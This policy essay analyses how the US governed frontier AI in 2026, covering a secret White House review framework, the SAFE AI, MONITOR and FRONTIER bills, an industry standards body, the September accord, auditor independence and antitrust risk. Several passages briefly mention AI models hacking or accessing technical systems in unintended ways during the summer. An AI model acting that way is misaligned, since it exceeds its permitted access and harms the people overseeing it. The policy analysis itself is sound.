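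The administration began restricting models before the framework was ready. In mid-June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cited Politico. Khan blamed a lack of preparation, since an administration that dismisses a risk doesn't hire people who understand it.

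The companies also wanted a formal process. A trade group representing some of the leading developers said so publicly, but other industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House in case it responded with more export controls. The companies had a lot of access to the administration but still couldn't predict what it would do, which is unusual for companies that critics accuse of capturing their regulators.

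The government drafted the framework, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly submitted edits. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the text. 高 reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been complete.

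Two people at the meeting said that the administration would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of models whose weights anyone can download, according to 高. Leaving out these models is odd for a policy about hacking, since a developer can't recall such a model once someone finds it dangerous. The omission suited Meta and Nvidia, which favour downloadable models. It may also have a practical explanation, because early access for trusted partners makes less sense for a model that everybody will soon have. The White House confirmed that it would give details of the framework only to the companies that attended, so outsiders can't tell why it left these models out.

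CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

Officials had a reasonable case for some secrecy. If they published the exact hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn which attacks the government worries about most. Trump's order had provided for some confidential benchmarks from the start, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). But these risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who the trusted partners are, or what happens when a model does badly.

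Letting companies edit a government's draft is not wrong in itself, since officials can draw on the companies' knowledge and keep the final say. But in this case nobody else could comment, or compare the text before and after the edits. When the large developers got their own workshops on the European code, critics could at least check what changed in the next draft. The public knows much more about the risk rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote for themselves than about their government's rules for them.

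The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. After June, companies had seen the alternative. A strong government backstop usually makes industry rules more credible, but companies need to know what will trigger it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and called for clear rules in law.

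### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. The first, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, a turnaround that *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Two Democratic representatives and one Republican released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

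All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bills differ on who decides what counts as safe.

| Bill | Who sets the safety standards | Who tests the models | When the government can stop a release |
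|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR | The regulator, through a licensing system | Independent verification organisations | Always, because every advanced model needs approval first |
| FRONTIER | Nobody; it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | If the model is dangerous |

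SAFE AI moves furthest from self-regulation. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which would close the gap in which the OpenAI and Anthropic test incidents happened. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body that tests models, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. No company framework contains similar provisions.

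Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). FINRA and the nuclear operators' institute show that some industries do police themselves to a degree, but with the backing of a federal regulator, so her conclusion about AI is better supported than her claim about all industries.

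In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for standards set by government instead of by AI companies (ARI, 2026). SAFE AI would meet that demand. FRONTIER would not, though it is still stronger than what the industry has offered. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

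FRONTIER and MONITOR would need enough good verification organisations, and the results from Gujarat suggest that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays them. SAFE AI avoids that problem but needs government staff. METR recently put six people inside Anthropic. A team of that size at each of ten developers would total 60 people, which is small for a federal agency. The difficult part would be finding 60 people who understand frontier models and will accept a government salary while developers compete for them.

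Penalties could also grow. The discussion draft behind FRONTIER allowed fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. If Heron's developer released its model five weeks early without the filter, it could owe $35 million by the time the filter was ready, compared with a gain of $50 million. That is much closer to a deterrent than California's $1 million, and a second violation over the same period could bring the fines above the gain.

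None of these rules will bind anyone soon. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the law passed, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, its safety standards would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

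Eighteen months is not slow for public rule-making, since NIST took that long to write a text with no legal force. But a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. Congress could shorten the wait by making an existing text, such as the European code's safety chapter, the minimum standard until the new regulator writes its own. Most of the leading American developers have already signed that chapter, so they would find it hard to argue that it is unworkable.

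### The efforts side by side

No government has yet combined speed, openness and binding force. The White House finished its text within a two-month deadline but kept it secret, and NIST consulted widely on a text that isn't binding. The European code comes closest. It took about as long as the companies' own frameworks, applies the same rules to competing companies, and is now backed by large fines, but its drafters let the companies set the most important numbers.

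Independence from industry seems to depend less on who writes a text than on who can see the drafts. Companies influenced nearly all of these texts, but where governments published each version, critics could see what the companies may have gained and object before the text was final.

| Effort | Time taken | Specificity | Uptake | Enforcement | Independence from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
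| EU code of practice | Nine months; ten weeks late | Common risks and reporting deadlines, but companies set thresholds | 26 signatories by August 2025; Meta refused | Fines of up to 3% of turnover since August 2026 | Independent chairs and public drafts; complaints of privileged access |
| EU technical standards | Over three years; missed the April 2025 deadline | Detailed, but for high-risk products, not frontier models | Too early to say | Through the AI Act, once the rules apply | Low; company staff and consultants fill much of the committee |
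| NIST framework | 25 months from the law, 18 from the first request for comments | Low; sets no limit on risk | Widely cited, hard to measure | None | Agency wrote it after open consultation |
| SB 53 | About 20 months, counting the vetoed bill | Fixed topics; companies write the content | Compulsory for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Legislature wrote the law; companies write the frameworks |
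| RAISE Act | Nine months to signature, 22 to taking effect | Similar to SB 53 | Compulsory from January 2027 | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Weakened after industry lobbying |
| June 2026 review framework | Two months; deadline met | Unknown, because the text is secret | Unknown; leaves out downloadable models | None formally, but export controls in practice | Government wrote it; three companies jointly edited it |
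| SAFE AI | Not law; most measures 18 months after passage | High; government-set standards | Would be compulsory | Blocked releases, civil penalties and liability | High, if the government can hire evaluators |
| MONITOR | Not law | Approval for each advanced model | Would be compulsory | Refusal of a licence | Depends on who pays the verifiers |
| FRONTIER | Not law | Low; no binding federal standards | Would be compulsory | Blocked releases | Depends on who pays the verifiers |

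## The American attempt of 2026: a joint standards body and the White House accord

Even if Congress passes one of these bills early in 2027, its main standards might not apply until the autumn of 2028. For now, the United States relies on two voluntary schemes from September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that could write common rules but doesn't seem to have written any yet. The White House accord sets dates, but each signatory writes its own rules.

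### How a federal plan became a private one

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which gets most of its power from a statute and from the federal agency above it. The Trump administration considered giving an AI body some public authority too. Over the summer, officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan reported that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration.

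Trump had already hesitated over a milder measure. In late May he postponed a ceremony because he worried that a policy similar to the June order on voluntary government testing could reduce America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). He signed the June order less than two weeks later, but an order creating a standing regulator, even one run by the industry, was bound to be harder to sell.

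The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first. Officials would understandably rather approve a finished plan than settle a dispute between companies. But this approach lacked the main advantage of the European process, in which the chairs could decide between developers who wanted different rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing a joint standards body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. In about ten weeks, a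 proposal for a body modelled on FINRA had lost the government oversight that makes FINRA powerful.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The companies provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to reports that Stan summarised, it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The launch is still planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027. A working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but by early December the companies did not appear to have named one or published a list of members or a draft standard.

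It isn't clear who else would join. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) questioned whether the body could win broad acceptance in the industry. Acceptance may depend on its voting rules. If every member can veto a rule, the rule can be only as strict as the most reluctant member will accept, as probably happened with Australia's draft code for storage services. If a majority decides, a company that loses the vote can resign, which a stockbroker can't do without giving up its business.

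The body could still create a penalty by contract. Each member could deposit $100 million and lose it if it released a model before finishing the required tests. Heron's developer would have gained $50 million by skipping its five-week delay, so the deposit would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 50%. The contract would also have to hold the deposit for, say, a year after a member left, because otherwise a member could resign just before breaking a rule. Nobody has reported that the three companies are considering anything like this.

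The Standards Authority's independence will depend partly on who funds it and who appoints its leaders. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter on standards bodies in climate policy, calls on these bodies to publish the sources and amounts of their funding, keep industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives, and show how they dealt with each stakeholder's comments. The Standards Authority could adopt all of these practices before writing any technical rules. So far, though, the companies it would regulate are designing it and looking for its first chief executive.

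### The September accord and its author

Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about the White House accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

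Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the White House lunch that day (Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police' AI technology*), but neither company signed.

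The signatories made four commitments:

- to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment
- to give the staff who oversee models enough power to ensure that the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- to set up a board committee that reviews the reports of internal and external auditors

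None of these commitments requires a company to delay releasing a model. Heron's developer could install its controls, appoint its staff, hire an auditor and brief its board, and still release Heron on the day the trial ended.

The accord's text fits the views of Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted it. He had argued against delaying releases, had reportedly advised Trump against a joint standards body, and, like Huang, had stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. Under the accord, each company has its own controls, auditor and board committee. Zuckerberg may have got his way over the others' objections, or six rivals with a week to negotiate may have been unable to agree on anything that required them to coordinate.

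Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. Anthropic, which already had METR's staff working inside it, probably had to change the least. The accord may require more change from Nvidia, whose safety framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, and from xAI, which finished its framework about six months after the Seoul deadline. If so, its main benefit may be raising the weakest signatories' standards.

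### Whether the December dates are binding

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force. Some reports presented the dates as binding and others as voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which accurately calls them "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". The White House published the dates with the companies' agreement, which makes them official, but they aren't legally binding because nobody has identified a law or a contract under which a company could be punished for missing one. Stan also describes the pledges as still voluntary.

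A company could still get into legal trouble by lying about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and has long used that power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Shareholders can sue a listed company over seriously misleading statements. A company that admitted in January that it had no auditor would therefore probably face only embarrassment, but it could be sued if it falsely claimed to have one.

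The task force is meant to keep up the pressure. It adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has experience supervising FINRA from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

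The warning is hard to assess because the task force hasn't said what it would do to a company that fails. The administration could use export controls, as it did in June, but companies can't tell whether a missed deadline would trigger them.

The government's independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's testing center would be an obvious choice to check the auditors' work, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord, but it would be a reason to prefer a supervisor that doesn't answer to the president's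 staff.

### What a company can do alone by January

All five December promises are feasible because a company can keep each one without a competitor's agreement, but a company can also easily keep them while changing very little.

| Promise | Deadline | The least that would satisfy it | What would make it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Giving an existing team a new name | Power to stop a test or a release |
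| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract with an outside firm | Deep access, and permission to publish the findings |
| Roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A page listing planned work and dates | Milestones that an outsider can check |
| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | A short summary of current practice | Limits the company doesn't already meet, and a response when it exceeds them |
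| Board committee review | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, because companies only "aim" to hold it | Audit results that reach the committee without management editing them |

The least demanding version would still have some value. If a company names a team, outsiders know who was responsible when something goes wrong. They can also compare a published roadmap with what happened, and the company will find it awkward to cancel a signed contract with an auditor.

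A bigger problem is that companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor that starts early might be tempted to help write those standards, and would then be checking its own work. Rules for accountants restrict this, but nobody has announced similar rules for AI auditors.

The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by 31 January, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to answer one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An audit that began on 1 January and took as long would end on about 20 March. At their first meetings, the committees can probably confirm that the team, contract and standards exist, but they won't yet know whether the controls work.

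The controls may also be narrow. According to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, they should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. This is a natural response to the summer's intrusions, but Heron was dangerous because it helped people plan biological attacks, which a model can do while behaving exactly as its owner expects.

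### What rivals would have to agree on

Once the companies try to write rules together, progress will probably be much slower, though some subjects are easier than others.

A common rule on reporting incidents looks the most achievable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the European code, which already sets reporting deadlines, and California's law sets others. The Standards Authority could adopt the shortest of these deadlines and define an incident broadly enough to include the Hugging Face breach, which the European and Californian definitions may not cover.

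Setting qualifications for auditors is harder. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the developers or have friends who do. If the Standards Authority copied the independence rules for accountants, it might exclude METR, one of the few organisations that have done this work in depth. If it ignored such ties, certification would be less credible. It could reasonably compromise by barring anyone with a financial interest in a developer, requiring auditors to disclose social ties, and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

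Common thresholds and test methods are the hardest to establish. The companies might not classify the invented model Egret the same way under their existing thresholds for biological weapons. They would have to choose a baseline, decide how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and reveal enough of their private tests for competitors to trust the scores. All three have belonged to the Frontier Model Forum since 2023, and their thresholds still differ. That is discouraging, although the Forum was not set up to impose common rules.

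The European chairs took just over nine months to write a common code, even though they could overrule any company. The Australian associations took nearly a year. If the three AI companies worked at a similar pace from September 2026, they would finish their first full standards between June and September 2027. The companies could launch the Standards Authority on time, but at first it would have only a chief executive and perhaps a rule on incidents.

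### Agreements between competitors

The companies must also comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal with almost no inquiry into the reasons. Customers and competitors who can prove a loss can recover three times the amount.

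Sharing a test or a form for reporting incidents carries little legal risk, since competitors in many industries share technical standards. A promise that no member will release a model until its safeguards are ready is riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output. Unfortunately, that promise would also do the most to reduce the disadvantage cautious companies face against competitors.

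Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not overrule it. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that a shared delay covers only models that fail a test and ends once a particular safeguard works. That would be a much better argument than a general claim that AI development is moving too fast.

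The law also protects smaller companies from standards that their rivals have rigged. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to help keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The recruits joined the association that wrote the code and voted at its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker could not escape antitrust liability by calling this an attempt to influence government, even though many states and cities adopted the code as law. A developer that publishes its models' weights could bring a similar complaint if competitors wrote a standard that only closed models could meet.

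The three companies gave up some legal protection when they gave up government oversight. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust suits because Congress had put a federal agency in charge of them. Informal encouragement doesn't give the same protection. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had known of and approved it. Trump's signature on the accord therefore wouldn't protect an agreement to delay models. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chairman of the task force, became chairman of the FTC in 2025, which may reassure companies that this administration won't sue them. But state attorneys general, private companies or a later administration still could.

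There are ways to reduce the risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't bind anyone else. If a standards body's procedures are open, balanced and fair, a 2004 law reduces the damages it may have to pay, but the law doesn't cover the companies taking part. Congress could grant an exemption. It could also write the threshold into law, as some of the federal bills would do, so that each developer would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors.

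### Who will audit, and who will pay

The accord's signatories have to find auditors before anyone has defined what the auditors must do. The Standards Authority plans to certify auditors, but it may not exist by 31 December, so the first contracts will probably go to firms that no AI body has approved. Large accountancy firms know how to check whether a company follows a procedure, but few of their staff can judge whether a test reveals a model's full abilities. Specialist evaluators can judge this, but they are small organisations. METR, one of these evaluators, takes no payment from Anthropic, so it isn't an auditor for hire in the usual sense.

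METR spent roughly 140 days of staff time on its one question about Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of how many people the audits would need. If a full audit covered five questions of that size, auditing six companies would take 4,200 days of staff time, or about 19 people working for a year. Finishing every audit within three months would take about 76 people. Both numbers would be small for an established profession, but AI auditing barely exists as one.

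Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more truthful when somebody else chose and paid them and a second team checked their work. The Standards Authority could instead collect money from its members, assign an auditor to each and pay the auditors itself. At least one founder might support this, since Anthropic has suggested assigning evaluators at random. A flat fee like Gujarat's could raise antitrust problems, because it could look like an agreement among buyers to fix what they pay. A board independent of the members could set the fee more safely.

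A small market makes it harder for auditors to be independent. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards if a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row. Even an AI auditor that worked for all six signatories and nobody else would get about 17% of its income from its average client, so at least one client would exceed the 15% threshold.

The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls work and whether systems behave as their designers intended. An honest auditor could therefore report that a weak control works as intended. To judge whether the control is strong enough, someone would have to compare it with a standard that the company didn't write.

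### Companies outside the deal

Neither scheme covers every frontier AI developer. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the accord but are not among the planners of the Standards Authority. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside both schemes.

A partial agreement can still be useful if its members are ahead of everyone outside it. If the strongest outsider is four months behind, the members could all wait five weeks for a filter like Heron's without losing their lead, but they couldn't wait a year. A shared framework among the leaders could therefore allow short delays to fix particular problems, which is roughly what most frameworks call for. It would be much less able to support a long pause.

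Smaller developers worry instead that the leaders' rules will apply to them too. Cohere has questioned who gets to define the rules for AI, and Mistral objects to safety measures that assume a developer keeps its models on its own servers. A certified audit that costs Google almost nothing relative to its sales could be a serious expense for either company. The Standards Authority could limit the burden by applying its rules only to models above a certain level of ability, but it would also have to give smaller companies some influence over that level, since their models could cross it later.

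### A start or a substitute

Critics mostly object to letting the companies decide how strict the rules are. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government to decide this instead. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a separate letter to Trump, urged him to publish the secret framework for reviewing models and to develop it transparently. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, also criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan.

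Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further than most. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Evidence from other industries broadly supports his view that government power is needed, but "only" is too strong. Voluntary inspections probably helped make nuclear plants safer, although they had a regulator's backing.

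Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and "isn't the only thing we will ever do," which is a reasonable reply. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was considering whether to give it legal force. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in ways that make models safer.

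The accord could make a later law easier to pass. Once six companies have safety teams and outside auditors, they would struggle to convince Congress that these are impractical. Australia's regulator made a similar argument, based on the fact that some storage services were already detecting known abuse images. Legislators could then focus on what the accord lacks, such as rules on who chooses the auditors and what happens after a bad result.

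But the accord could also give politicians a reason to wait. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus on legislation "elusive". In the invented example of a voluntary plan that makes a law less likely, the public gained if the law had little chance to begin with and lost if it was already likely. Similarly, the accord did the public little harm if Congress was never going to act in 2026. It would do more harm if it weakened one of the bills now before Congress or their successors in 2027.

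So far it doesn't seem to have stopped legislators. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the same day the companies agreed their deadlines. Public opinion also gives legislators a reason to continue. The Straits Times reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

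If the accord is a start, the companies could show it fairly easily in early 2027 by setting a date for the first audits to finish, publishing at least a summary of each one, and agreeing that the Standards Authority or a public agency will choose the next auditors. None of these steps requires a breakthrough in model testing.

### Ten principles in two months

Another agreement from the same week shows what companies can settle quickly with an outside drafter. After King Charles III invited a group to Dumfries House in Scotland, AI developers negotiated ten principles for responsible development in about two months. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles include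 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The foundation describes the companies' commitments as creating "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. This promise is so general that a company would find it very hard to break, and an outsider would find it just as hard to prove a breach. The September accord took about a week and is easier to check, at least where it requires a company to hire someone, such as an auditor. The Dumfries text took seven weeks longer and had a neutral drafter, but evidently neither made it more demanding on that point. The drafter had no power to overrule the companies. Microsoft was willing to sign the principles but not the accord. One reason may be that a promise to hire an auditor is a more definite obligation than a promise to be human-centred, though the company may have had others.
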